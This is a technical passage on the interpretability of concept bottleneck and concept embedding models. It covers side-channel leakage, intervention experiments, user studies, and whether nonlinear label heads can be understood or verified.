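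The same problem affects another of their tests. They trained a CEM on 28 bird concepts and used its vectors to predict the 84 concepts they had left out. A linear classifier got 94.3% of these right from the CEM's vectors and 91.8% from the hybrid model's units, which they take as evidence that the vectors are more interpretable. But all photographs of a species share one concept list, so vectors that encoded the species would also predict the missing concepts. The paper's plots show that, among birds with the same value for a concept, the vectors cluster by species.

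Saralajew and colleagues tested more directly whether the concept scores account for the predictions. A linear classifier trained to predict the species reached 69.7% accuracy from a CEM's 112 concept scores alone and 75.0% from its vectors, while the CEM itself reached 76.9%. With a CEM trained on the crowdworkers' original marks for each photograph, the classifier reached 52.2% from the scores and 68.6% from the vectors, while the CEM reached 67.5%. For an ordinary joint concept bottleneck model, the gap between the model and the classifier on its scores was much smaller, at 3.6 points with the voted labels and 1.0 with the original marks. A nonlinear classifier might recover more from the CEM's scores, so part of the gap could reflect interactions between concepts.

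They also blurred the part of the bird that a concept describes, such as the wing for a concept about wing colour. The CEM's score for the concept fell by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.017 when a random area was blurred. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. Someone reading only the concept scores would have seen little sign of these changes.

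Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023) raised an early objection to the CEM in *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*. Eight of the ten also wrote the CEM paper, including its first author. They argue that concept embeddings weaken interpretability because the individual entries have no clear meaning. If the vector for "yellow" begins 2.3, 0.3, −3.5, nobody can say what the 2.3 stands for. They add that a simple head does not help, because a logistic regression or a decision tree over such entries still gives rules that people cannot interpret.

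The Deep Concept Reasoner uses the concept vectors only to build a rule, then applies the rule to the concept scores. For each label, one small network determines from a concept's vector whether the concept matters, and another determines whether it should be present or absent. In the paper's example, the rule for "banana" is "not round and yellow", and "soft" does not matter. If the scores are 0.1 for "round" and 0.8 for "yellow", then "not round" has a truth value of 0.9 and "yellow" has a truth value of 0.8. The rule's value is the smaller of the two, 0.8, and a reader can check every step of this calculation.

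The Deep Concept Reasoner writes a new rule for each input, and Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that its overall behaviour may not be directly interpretable. Debot and Marra argue that it still has a side channel, which now carries the choice of rule. Suppose that five concepts are all present and the rule requires all five. A rule that required only two of them would give the same answer, and so would one that was always true. A person can read the rule but cannot see why the network chose it.

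### Predictions with the side channel switched off

Debot and Marra propose a way to measure how much a model depends on its side channel. They describe all such models by one formula,

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) × p(z | x) × p(y | c, z),

where c is the concepts, z is whatever the side channel carries, and the sum runs over all their possible values. In a CEM, z is the set of "present" and "absent" vectors. To switch the side channel off, they replace p(z | x), which depends on the image, with a distribution p(z) that is the same for every image. The image can then affect the label only through the concepts.

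The replacement can be the side channel's average value over the training images, if the model is already trained, or a fixed value that the model learns during training. In a CEM, either choice gives every image the same c⁺ and c⁻ for each concept. This produces exactly the ordinary linear bottleneck model described above if the CEM has its original linear head, and a bottleneck model with an MLP head if it has Debot and Marra's four-layer head.

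The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the model predicts the same label with the side channel on and off. Debot and Marra prefer it to an earlier measure, the concept completeness score, which estimates how much of the information about the label the concepts contain. The completeness score can be high even if the head ignores the concepts, because the head can get the same information from the side channel.

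Because the SIS comes from a sample of images, it has a margin of error. Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often an average over n independent images can be wrong by ε or more:

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

A measured score of 60% on 1,000 test images gives a 95% confidence interval of about 55.7% to 64.3%, not 58% to 62% as they say. Setting the right-hand side of the inequality to 0.05 with n = 1,000 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000) ≈ 0.043. A margin of two points requires about 4,600 images.

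The score also needs a baseline. Suppose that 80% of the correct answers in a yes-or-no task are "no", and that a model is always right but uses only its side channel. If it answers "no" to every input once the side channel is off, its SIS is 80%, even though it never used the concepts. Averaging the vectors can instead make the score too low, because the head may never have received anything like the average vector in training, and its answers could change for that reason alone.

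Debot and Marra also use the idea in training. They add a penalty for the difference between the model's predictions with the side channel on and off, weighted by a value β that the developer chooses. A larger β makes the model depend less on its side channel but usually makes it less accurate.

They tested this on five models. Three have heads they regard as readable: the Deep Concept Reasoner, a model that picks one rule from a learned rulebook, and a model whose linear head receives the concepts along with unnamed units. The other two, their version of the CEM and a network that receives concepts and unnamed units, have neural heads. They used hard concepts and did not let the label error change the concept scores, so the side channel was the only route for extra information.

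The CelebA experiments used about 200,000 faces. The models predicted whether the person was labelled male, young and attractive, using other facial attributes as concepts, which do not fully determine the answers. Models trained only for accuracy had low SIS values, meaning that switching off the side channel often changed their answers. The penalty raised SIS considerably and made the models respond more to interventions. Two existing methods for making a model use its concepts more, including randomly switching off the side channel during training, raised SIS by less.

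The penalty did not always lower accuracy much. On CelebA, the best linear head with unnamed units reached 84.94% without it and 84.75% with it. Many of the largest weights for "young" belonged to unnamed units without the penalty, whereas the large weights belonged to named concepts such as grey hair when it was applied. The original weights were just as easy to list, but they poorly explained why the model predicted that someone was young.

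### Why linear heads depend more on the side channel

The second task was to add two handwritten digits, with concepts that record which digit each image shows. These concepts are enough to compute the sum, so no model needs a side channel to supply missing information. The models with neural heads still depended on theirs when Debot and Marra trained them only for accuracy, but with the penalty they stayed accurate without the side channel. The models with readable heads were either very accurate and entirely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate.

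Debot and Marra attribute this to what the heads can express. A side channel can supply information that the concepts lack, but also combinations of concepts that the head cannot compute. A linear head can compute XOR if one unnamed unit encodes "the first concept without the second" and another encodes the reverse, because it then only has to add them. A model with a linear head must therefore rely on its side channel more than a model with a neural head to reach the same accuracy on such a task, so making the head readable can make its inputs less readable.

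The addition task exaggerates the problem, however. In Debot and Marra's models, the head has a separate yes-or-no output for each possible sum, and a prediction counts as correct only if every output is right. A linear head cannot compute the outputs for sums from 1 to 17, because each contains an XOR, but it could add the digits correctly if it picked the sum with the highest score. The linear models therefore fail this task partly because of the output layer. The rulebook model also failed, but when Debot and Marra gave it rules extracted from decision trees, it reached near-perfect accuracy with almost no dependence on the side channel.

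The XOR argument still applies to the original CEM. Its linear head cannot express an interaction between concepts unless the vectors change from image to image, even when the concepts fully determine the label. Debot and Marra's experiments don't measure this effect, because the CEM they tested had a neural head that could combine the concepts itself.

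## Does changing a concept and seeing the prediction change count as interpretability?

Even if a radiologist cannot read the rule inside an MLP head, she can change the score for joint space narrowing, keep the other nine findings fixed and see whether the grade drops. On one view, this is enough to make the model interpretable, whether or not its head is linear.

### The argument from intervention

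In a plain concept bottleneck model, the head receives only the scores that the radiologist can check and overwrite. When she overwrites a score, the head computes exactly what grade the model would have given if the score had been different. She can therefore find out which scores a grade depended on, and she can correct the grade by correcting the scores. None of this requires reading the head's weights, so it applies to an MLP head as well as to a weighted sum.

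Koh and colleagues say interventions make concept bottleneck models interpretable by giving explanations such as "if the model did not think the joint space was too narrow", it would not have predicted severe arthritis. Reading the concept scores is not enough to give such explanations. One of their comparison models learns to predict the concepts and the label side by side from the same internal values. It misidentified 16.2% of the birds, fewer than any of their bottleneck models, but overwriting its concept scores does not change the predicted label, which does not depend on them.

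Koh and colleagues also tried to read concepts out of an ordinary network after training, using linear probes, which are weighted sums of the network's internal values fitted to predict a concept. On the birds, the probes got about 9% of the concepts wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. They argue that even an accurate probe might show that the network has detected a narrow joint space, but not whether the grade depends on it. They also did not see how to change the internal values so that only that one concept changed.

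Koh and colleagues' claim has two limits. The answers are about the model, not the knee, and they are valid only if the predicted concepts match the true ones. If the unit named "joint space narrowing" tracks the patient's age, setting it to "none" tests the effect of age. Koh and colleagues estimate the match by measuring concept accuracy on held-out images, but they warn that a model relying on a spurious pattern can still score well if those images share it.

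### Correcting the knee X-ray model

Koh and colleagues simulated the radiologist by replacing the model's scores with the values real radiologists had recorded. They ordered the ten findings using the validation images, then corrected them in that order for every X-ray. Correcting just two findings reduced the root-mean-square error (RMSE) from above 0.4 to about 0.3, which nearly halves the mean squared error.

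Some of this gain arises because radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade, so each corrected score gives the head some of the evidence behind the right one. The gain shows that the head uses correct findings well on average, but not that the person entering them understands how it does so.

The training method also mattered. Without corrections, the independently trained model had slightly higher error than the sequential and joint ones (0.435 compared with 0.418), but it was the best of the three after Koh and colleagues replaced all ten predicted findings with the radiologists' values. Its head was the only one that had been trained on those values. In one joint model, Koh and colleagues reduced the weight on the concept error from 1 to 0.01. Replacing this model's scores with the true values slightly increased its error. Its ten units still had the right names, but their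 scores no longer matched the findings well enough for a correction to help.

Koh and colleagues then replaced the three-layer MLP head with a linear one. The two versions were about equally accurate before any corrections, but corrections helped the linear version less. They found this surprising and could not explain it. The same difference appeared in independently trained models, whose heads had learned from true concept values, so unfamiliar input cannot be the cause. They concluded that the flexibility of the head has a large effect of its own.

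One possible explanation is that errors in the concept scores mask the linear head's error until someone corrects the scores. Suppose that wrong concept scores add 0.16 to the mean squared error of both versions, and that the linear head adds another 0.02 because the grading rule is not quite a weighted sum. The RMSE is then √0.16 = 0.40 with the MLP head and √0.18 ≈ 0.42 with the linear head, a difference that is hard to detect. Once all the scores are right, only the head's error remains, and the RMSE is 0 with the MLP head and √0.02 ≈ 0.14 with the linear head.

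This result is a problem for the argument from intervention. If a model is more interpretable when corrections improve it more, then the MLP version is more interpretable, even though its rule is the one nobody can read. A defender could accept this, since a radiologist mainly wants corrections to lead to the right grade. But the improvement measures how well the head uses correct findings, which doesn't require anyone to understand the head.

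### Which corrections help and which do harm

The size of the improvement also depends on which concepts the expert corrects. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) found that halving the error took 43 corrections when they corrected bird concepts in random order, but only 12 when they started with the concepts with the most uncertain predictions (probabilities closest to 0.5).

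Another of their methods runs the head twice for each concept, once with the concept set to 0 and once with it set to 1, and weights the two results by the concept's predicted probability. The expert then corrects the concept with the largest expected effect on the prediction. For k concepts this takes 2k + 2 runs of the head, or 226 for the bird dataset, which take little time compared with the expert's work. This was the best practical method on SkinCon, a collection of skin disease images annotated with concepts by experts.

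Both methods work with an MLP head because neither requires anyone to read it. They are also a reason not to treat the gain from corrections as a measure of interpretability, because the same model can need 43 corrections or 12 while its head remains equally readable.

When Shin and colleagues corrected all the bird concepts, the error fell to zero, but with the voted labels, correcting every concept in effect tells the model the species. On SkinCon, the error was still about 29% after they corrected every concept. On artificial data where they hid half of the concepts that determine the label, it was still about 13%.

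Correcting concepts can make predictions worse. On SkinCon, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones increased the average error of the sequential and joint models, whichever concepts Shin and colleagues chose to correct. They suspect that the concepts were too limited for the task and that leakage was involved. If a head has learned to use extra information in the soft scores, a correction to 0 or 1 removes that information.

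In another test, they used only bird photographs for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. Instead, the error rose to more than seven times its original level. The cause was the common practice of setting a concept to 0 when the relevant part of the bird is not visible. A black tern photographed with its wings hidden still belongs to a species with black wings, and the head has learned to associate that species with them. Koh and colleagues had avoided this problem by correcting only visible concepts.

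Correcting a concept to match the photograph can make the species prediction worse. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts and a few have white ones, but the majority vote labels them all black. If the model correctly predicts white underparts for one of the exceptions, it may get the species wrong. The species prediction then improves only if someone changes the score to black, and entering the true color would make it worse.

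Shin and colleagues point out that this could also be unfair to people. Suppose a model predicts occupation from a photograph, race is one of the concepts, and most physicians in the training data are white. After a majority vote, the model might recognise an Asian physician only if it got the physician's race wrong.

### Good responses from a model with a side channel

A model can respond well to concept corrections even when much of its prediction comes from information outside its concepts. Debot and Marra point out that the response depends on how much the model uses its concepts, on its architecture, and on whether the corrected values resemble what the head received in training. Only the first factor relates to representation interpretability, and only partly, because a model can rely heavily on its concepts and still get a lot of information about the label from a side channel.

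Suppose a head computes the grade as narrowing + spurs + z, where narrowing and spurs are 0 or 1 and z is an unnamed number that the model computes from the X-ray. Changing narrowing from 0 to 1 always raises the grade by one, as a radiologist would expect. But two knees with identical findings can get grades of 1 and 2 if z is 0 for one and 1 for the other. So the grade can respond to narrowing as expected even when the findings don't explain why two knees get different grades.

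This can also make corrections fail. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) studies test images that differ from the training images, for example because of added noise. An expert may still be able to read a noisy X-ray, so her corrections should be especially useful here. Correcting every concept made a plain bottleneck model as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones, but the CEM remained significantly less accurate on the noisy images.

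In a CEM, a correction only selects one of two vectors that the model computes from the image, so noise in the image still reaches the head. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this effect leakage poisoning. In a plain bottleneck model, a correction replaces the concept's score with a constant. Once every concept is corrected, the head receives the same input for the noisy image as for the clean one, so it gives the same answer whether it is linear or an MLP.

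They propose a minimum standard, which they call bounded intervenability. After an expert corrects some of the concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best possible guess from those corrected values alone, no matter how the image has been altered. For example, if an ideal guesser who knew only that the joint space is narrow would get the grade right 70% of the time, a model given this correction should be right at least 70% of the time.

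This standard conflicts with the aim of recovering accuracy when the concepts are incomplete, because that requires extra information from the image to reach the head even after a correction. Their compromise, MixCEM, gives each concept a pair of fixed vectors and adds an image-specific part to each:

c⁺ = (fixed "present" vector) + (1 − H(p)) × (image-specific part),

with the same form for c⁻. Here H(p) is the entropy of the concept's probability p, which measures how uncertain the prediction is. It is 1 at p = 0.5 and 0 at p = 0 or 1. A concept with p = 0.99 keeps about 92% of its image-specific part, and a concept with p = 0.5 loses all of it. This works because the model tends to be less certain about the concepts in unfamiliar images, so the side channel shrinks when it is most likely to do harm.

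Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that MixCEM was significantly more accurate than strong competing models after concepts were corrected, on both familiar and unfamiliar images. But on familiar images, where the model is usually confident, the side channel stays almost fully open. So although MixCEM fixes the failed corrections, it is still unclear whether the concepts explain the prediction.

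Setting concepts to deliberately wrong values can help detect a side channel, because a model whose label largely bypasses its concepts should lose little accuracy. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) applied this test to the CEM and to a new model, LDCBM, designed to tie each concept to its own part of the network. When every concept value was wrong, LDCBM lost more accuracy than the CEM, which suggests that its label depends more on the concepts. The paper also considers that LDCBM may respond more because its bottleneck has a larger capacity.

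### Corrections to an ordinary black box

Another objection is that intervention may be too easy a test. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to correct concepts in an ordinary network that has no bottleneck and was trained without concept labels. If interpretability requires only that concepts can be corrected, such a network is interpretable too.

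Their method begins with a probe q, which they train on a small set of images with concept labels to predict the concepts from z, the activations (internal values) at one layer of the network. When a user enters concept values c′, the method looks for new activations z′ that minimise

λ × (error of q(z′) against c′) + (distance between z and z′).

The first term makes the probe's prediction agree with the user, the second keeps the activations close to the original ones, and λ sets the balance between them. The rest of the network then computes a new label from z′.

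Suppose a layer has two activations, z = (1, −2), and the probe for "fracture" computes 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂. The result is −1, which means "absent". If the user says there is a fracture and the target is +1, the nearest activations that give +1 are z′ = (2.2, −0.4). The network then continues from z′.

Laguna and colleagues also define a measure of how well this works, called intervenability, which is the average prediction error before the corrections minus the average error after them. Because this measure is differentiable, they can train a network to increase it. In the version they tested, they kept the layers up to z unchanged and adjusted the later ones until the network predicted the right labels from corrected activations.

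They tested the method on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The label was whether the radiologist's report recorded "no finding", and the concepts were 13 other items extracted from the same reports. Correcting concepts did not help the original black box, but after the extra training it helped the network more than it helped a concept bottleneck model. Even without corrections, the retrained network had an AUROC of 0.808, compared with 0.789 for the original black box and 0.765 for the bottleneck model.

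On artificial data, the extra training still worked with only about 50 concept-labelled examples, 0.5% of the original 10,000. Laguna and colleagues also converted black boxes into bottleneck models by training a new head on the probe's concept predictions. On the chest X-rays and on artificial data with incomplete concepts, corrections gave these models little benefit and sometimes made them worse. The models with a real bottleneck therefore responded worse to corrections than a retrained network without one.

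A defender of the argument from intervention could accept that the retrained network is interpretable. Laguna and colleagues partly support this view, since they say that intervenability together with a probe can help to evaluate how interpretable a black box is. But they also describe ordinary networks as not interpretable by design. If a small labelled set and some retraining are enough to make a network interpretable, the word no longer distinguishes concept bottleneck models from the black boxes they were supposed to replace.

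A better reply is that a correction in a bottleneck model is the value that the head receives, while in a black box many activations match the same correction and the method has to choose among them. In the example, the activations (2.2, −0.4) and (0.6, 0.8) both make the probe's result +1. If the rest of the network answers "yes" exactly when the first activation is above 1, it answers "yes" from (2.2, −0.4) and "no" from (0.6, 0.8). What the network would have predicted "if there had been a fracture" therefore depends on the probe, on λ and on how the method measures distance. Laguna and colleagues chose the Euclidean distance for their main experiments and acknowledge that these choices affect how well corrections work.

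A plain bottleneck model and the retrained black box also differ when a user corrects every concept. In the plain model, the corrected concepts determine the label, since nothing else reaches the head. In the black box, as in a CEM, two images with identical corrected concepts can still have different activations and get different labels. Someone who counts intervention as interpretability can therefore require both that users can correct concepts and that the label depends only on the concepts. A plain bottleneck model with an MLP head meets both requirements as long as its concept scores don't leak extra information, while the retrained black box and the CEM fail the second.

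Under this reply, a model with an MLP head can still count as interpretable, but only if it also has representation interpretability, which intervention alone doesn't supply. A model has or lacks this property whether or not anyone corrects its concepts. Intervention is then a way to use the model and a partial test of whether its concepts matter.

Laguna and colleagues give another reason not to use intervenability as a measure of interpretability. If a network's activations already match the concepts almost perfectly, replacing them with the true values barely improves its predictions, so intervenability is close to zero. A model whose concept encoder never made a mistake would therefore score zero with any head, including a weighted sum that is easy to interpret.

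They also make a practical case for corrections that doesn't rely on calling the model interpretable. A doctor who disagrees with a prediction could overrule it. But if the relation between findings and diagnosis is nonlinear and unknown to her, she may be able to correct the findings without being able to work out the diagnosis. On this view, corrections are most useful when the user doesn't know the rule, so an unreadable head is no obstacle.

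### What people do with corrections

All the corrections so far came from recorded answers, not from users. Koh and colleagues say this makes their bird results optimistic, because experts make mistakes. They suggest that a radiologist working with the knee model might do better than either alone, but say that showing this would take careful studies with people.

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) ran two such studies in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In the first, 363 people decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. The concepts were cues such as time pressure or a request for a reply, which are partly a matter of judgement. In the second, 342 people decided which of two sparrow species a photograph showed, using visible features such as a striped chest. Few participants would have known the birds, but the features were easier to check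 than the email cues.

Each model had six concepts and a linear head, with one weight per concept and no constant. Bogani and colleagues assigned each participant to one of four conditions: no help, the model's predicted label, the label with the six concepts as coloured boxes, or the same boxes with the option to change them. Clicking a box switched its concept on or off, and the model updated its label. Bogani and colleagues chose ten items for everyone to classify. The model was right on eight of them by design, so someone who always followed it would have scored 80%.

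| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Predicted label | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

In both studies, people who saw the concepts did better than people without help. They also did slightly better than people who saw only the label, but that difference was not statistically significant. Letting people change the concepts added one point on the sparrows and nothing on the emails. On the emails, seeing the concepts helped mainly when the model was wrong. In those cases, people who saw fixed concepts answered 68% correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label.

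Participants mostly used corrections as intended. With the emails, they changed 22% of the concepts that differed from the recorded answer and 9% of those that matched it. With the sparrows, the rates were 33% and 5%. But they didn't change most of the wrong concepts, and about a third of the people who could make changes never made any.

In the email study, participants were no more accurate when they changed a concept (82%) than when they did not (83%). In the sparrow study, they were right 88% of the time when they changed a concept and 79% when they did not. After Bogani and colleagues excluded people who never changed a concept, accuracy in the sparrow study rose to 86%, significantly higher than with the label alone (p = 0.049). People who choose to interact may be more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because the same exclusion had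 no significant effect in the email study.

Changing concepts did little to protect people from the model's mistakes. On the sparrows the model got wrong, people who could change the concepts were right 60% of the time. The overall figures imply that people without help were right about 69% of the time on these birds, though the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the benefit came from the birds the model got right, where accuracy rose from 74% without help to 89% with adjustable concepts.

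The email study also shows that using "correct" concept values in the simulations is a strong assumption. Two of the researchers independently judged which concepts were present, and they agreed on 90% of the judgements for the sparrows but only 74% for the emails. If people often disagree about whether an email has an "operational tone", it is not clear which value a user should enter.

Bogani and colleagues also tested whether wrong concepts make people distrust correct labels, but only on the sparrows, where the researchers' own judgements were more reliable. People who saw fixed concepts were less willing to accept a correct label when more of the concepts were wrong. This did not happen among people who could change the concepts, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.042). The result is tentative because no photograph had more than two wrong concepts. In both studies,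 people who actively changed concepts were less likely than those who saw only the label to agree that the system could outperform a novice.

Earlier user studies were much smaller. Bogani and colleagues describe one by Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in which 13 people per group played Blackjack with help from a concept bottleneck model. It gave some evidence that changing concepts helps, especially when the model is less accurate, but players adjusted yes-or-no concepts with sliders, and every group had help. The same team also tested people with dermatology expertise on a realistic image task. That study had no separate groups that saw only the label or saw concepts they couldn't change, so it can't show which part of the support made a difference. In a 2023 study by Das, Chernova and Kim, concept explanations improved people's performance in two game-like tasks, but players could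 not change the concepts.

Bogani and colleagues' results do not show how people would fare with an MLP head. Their participants didn't see the linear head's weights, but they learned from the email instructions which class each concept pointed to: time pressure suggests fraud, and a request for a reply suggests a legitimate email. A note like this can be true for every email when the head is linear, because its weights are fixed. An MLP head does not guarantee that, because a concept's direction can depend on the other five.

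## What does a nonlinear head hide, and can it be recovered after training?

Two hard concepts, a and b, are enough to show how a concept can change direction. Suppose a head computes a label's score as

2a + 2b − 4ab.

If b is absent, switching a on raises the score by 2. If b is present, switching a on lowers it by 2, since 2 − 4 = −2. This is the XOR rule with its output doubled. Whether a counts for or against the label depends on b, so a developer could not tell users in general which it does.

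### One concept, many effects

A concept's effect is the score with the concept present minus the score with it absent, while all other concepts stay the same. In a linear head, the effect equals the concept's weight. In an MLP head with k concepts, it can differ for each of the 2^(k−1) combinations of the other concepts. Each of ten yes-or-no findings has 512 such combinations, and each of the 112 bird concepts has about 2.6 × 10³³.

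An intervention measures a concept's effect in one context, which is enough for a linear head. With ten concepts, a user can recover the constant and all the weights in 11 runs, one with every concept absent and one with each concept switched on alone. On the two-concept head above, the same procedure gives scores of 0, 2 and 2. A user who assumed that the effects add up would expect a score of 4 with both concepts present, but the score is 0.

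Averaging over contexts can hide the problem. Switching a on or off always moves the score by 2, but if b is present in half of the inputs, the average effect of a is zero, so a would look irrelevant in a chart of average effects.

The rule is in the head's weights, but no single weight holds the effect of a concept. The two-unit MLP that solves XOR computes this score too, with both terms doubled:

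2 ReLU(a + b) − 4 ReLU(a + b − 1).

Concept a enters both units with a weight of 1. When b is absent, only the first unit responds to a, and the effect of a is 2. When b is present, both units respond, and the effect is 2 − 4 = −2. A person can trace two units by hand, but the knee model's MLP head has 100, and which ones respond can differ from one X-ray to the next.

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model that predicted a lower risk of dying from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real because hospitals had treated asthma patients more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model for triage would have given those patients less care. In a linear head with an "asthma" concept, the rule would be one negative weight that a doctor could notice before anyone used the model. An MLP head could apply the rule only to, say, patients over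 65 without a fever, so a doctor who switched asthma on and off for a younger patient would not find it.

### Why critics want a rule they can read

Of the properties that Lipton says people might mean by transparency, the strictest is simulatability, which requires that a person can take in the whole model at once. In practice, a person should be able to work through every calculation from the input and the model's parameters in a reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still applies this standard and limits the depth of its decision trees to meet it. The knee model's linear head needs ten multiplications, while its MLP head needs 3,050, which would take a person about eight and a half hours for one X-ray at ten seconds each.

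Decomposability, another of Lipton's properties, requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning. The ten findings have intuitive meanings, but the MLP head's 100 hidden units don't.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls a function a black box if it is too complicated for any person to understand. Rudin disputes that developers need such functions to get good accuracy. She writes that complex classifiers often perform no better than simple ones when the data are structured and the features are meaningful. Concepts are meaningful features by design, so her claim should apply to label heads. It holds for the knee model, whose linear head was about as accurate as the MLP, but not for the pendulum task, where the true formula is a sine curve.

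Rudin proposes that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless the deployer can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. According to the later survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), this rule would probably keep almost all black boxes out of such decisions. The knee model's MLP head would probably fail the test. Its developers could object that the MLP version was more accurate after radiologists corrected the findings, so the result depends on whether accuracy is compared before or after corrections.

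Debot, Giannini and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning*, apply the objection to concept bottleneck models. They accept that a model with a black-box head is locally interpretable, because interventions show how the concepts affect the prediction for one input. But they argue that it isn't globally interpretable, because people can't tell how it will behave on inputs they haven't tried, and so can't check its decision process before deployment.

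Their example of a property worth checking is that a model should never predict "apple" when the concept "blue" is active. With a linear head and a yes-or-no output, this takes one sum. The highest score that the head can give a blue object is

constant + weight of "blue" + all the positive weights of the other concepts.

With a linear head and binary concepts, a developer can find the highest "apple" score a blue object could get by adding the bias, the weight on "blue", and every positive weight on the other concepts. If this score is below the threshold for "apple", the head will never call a blue object an apple, whatever values the encoder predicts for the other concepts. An MLP head has no such shortcut. With ten binary concepts, a developer can run all 512 patterns that include "blue", but with 112 there are too many to run.

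The forecasting test that Barbiero and colleagues propose in *Neural Interpretable Reasoning* is similar. They illustrate it with a thermostat whose owner has lost the manual. He learns what its eight-position wheel does by turning it and noticing whether he is comfortable. With 100 knobs, he would have to test every configuration. The paper also separates local from global understanding, since the owner might be able to forecast the effects of some wheel positions and not others. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) states the stricter version, in which the user's own model must give the same outputs as the system for any input.

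On this account, a user can learn a small system by intervening on it, without reading its mechanism. Whether she can do the same with an MLP head depends on how many concepts the head takes as input and whether they are hard or soft.

### Writing out the whole table

The most direct way to recover a head's rule is to run it on every possible input and list the results. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) points out that a bottleneck shortens this list. When the label depends only on the concepts, a user can ignore the pixels when predicting it, and one check covers every image with the same concept values.

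With ten hard concepts, the table has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows, and a computer can fill it in almost instantly. The table is exact, and a user can look up any case in it. She can also find the smallest and largest effect of each concept with 512 subtractions per concept. A finding whose effect ranges from −2 to +2 would stand out, and so would an asthma concept that lowers the risk for only one group of patients.

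The table also converts into a formula, because any function of hard concepts is a constant plus a term for each concept, each pair, each group of three, and so on, as in 2a + 2b − 4ab. Ten concepts give one constant, ten single terms, 45 pair terms and 968 larger ones. If the trained head uses only single concepts and pairs, 56 numbers describe it completely. If it also uses the larger terms, the formula can be as long as the table.

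Each additional concept doubles the table. A graphics processor that ran a small head a billion times per second would finish the table for 40 concepts in about 18 minutes, for 50 in 13 days and for 60 in 37 years. The table for the 112 bird concepts would take more than ten million times the age of the universe.

Most of those rows never occur in the bird dataset. It has 11,788 photographs, so it contains at most 11,788 concept patterns, and a developer could tabulate the head's output for just these. That table would not show what the head does when the encoder makes a new combination of mistakes or a user enters an unusual correction.

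A head that takes soft scores can't be written out as a finite table. A developer could evaluate it on a grid with five levels per concept, which gives about 9.8 million rows for ten concepts, or with steps of 0.01 from 0 to 1, which gives about 10²⁰. The output could still change unexpectedly between grid points. In principle, a ReLU network has a finite description because it is linear within each of a finite number of regions. But 50 hidden units with ten inputs can divide the input space into as many as 13 billion regions, and the knee model's head has a second layer of 50 units.

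### Minimal sufficient reasons

A user can ask for only part of the rule, called a sufficient reason. This is a set of concept values from one input that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other concepts take. The set is minimal if removing any concept breaks the guarantee.

Suppose a head predicts "severe" exactly when the joint space is narrow and at least one of two bone spurs is present. For a knee with all three findings, the prediction has two minimal sufficient reasons, narrowing with the first spur and narrowing with the second. Each is also a general rule, because any knee with those two findings gets the same prediction. Together they cover every case the head predicts as severe, so collecting enough sufficient reasons recovers the whole rule.

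Conversely, we can ask which changes would alter the prediction. In the same example, removing the narrowing would alter it, and so would removing both spurs. Any set of changes that alters the prediction must include at least one concept from every sufficient reason, because the prediction cannot change while a sufficient reason remains intact.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, use this relation to find both kinds of explanation in ordinary image classifiers. Because these networks have no bottleneck, Canizales and colleagues use CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to help locate the concepts as directions in the network's internal values. They test a set of concepts by erasing the others. "Harbour" alone was sufficient for some images of ships, and "forest" alone for some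 images of deer. A few short explanations were enough for most of the images studied.

A sufficient reason must keep the prediction the same however the other concepts are set, so directly confirming that two of the 112 bird concepts are sufficient would require running the head on all 2¹¹⁰ settings of the others. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the part of the network after the concepts is monotone, meaning that restoring an erased concept never moves the prediction away from the original one. A single run with all the other concepts erased is then enough, because if the prediction stays the same in that run, it also stays the same when any of them are restored. They report experiments that support the assumption for their classifiers.

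The assumption fails for the head that computes 2a + 2b − 4ab. Suppose it outputs "yes" when the score is at least 1. With both concepts present, the score is 0 and the output is "no". Erasing both also gives "no", so the single-run test would identify no concept as necessary for this output. But restoring a alone gives a score of 2 and changes the output to "yes". The single-run test is therefore unsafe for the kind of interaction that makes developers want an MLP head.

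A developer can also test random settings of the other concepts. If 1,000 of them all give the same prediction, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of settings would change it. This guarantee is weaker, and it covers many combinations that would never occur in a real image.

Even an exact sufficient reason may be long. If the head answers "yes" only when an odd number of ten findings is present, changing any one finding changes the answer. The only sufficient reason is then the values of all ten findings, which the user already has.

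### How hard the questions are

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, proved how the difficulty of such questions depends on the type of model. Their setting matches a head that takes hard concepts and outputs yes or no, though they did not study concept bottleneck models. They compared perceptrons, which are linear heads with a threshold; free binary decision diagrams, which are generalised decision trees where branches can merge but no path tests the same concept twice; and MLPs with ReLU units.

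| Question about a prediction | Perceptron | Decision diagram | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most m concepts change the answer? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most m concepts? | polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
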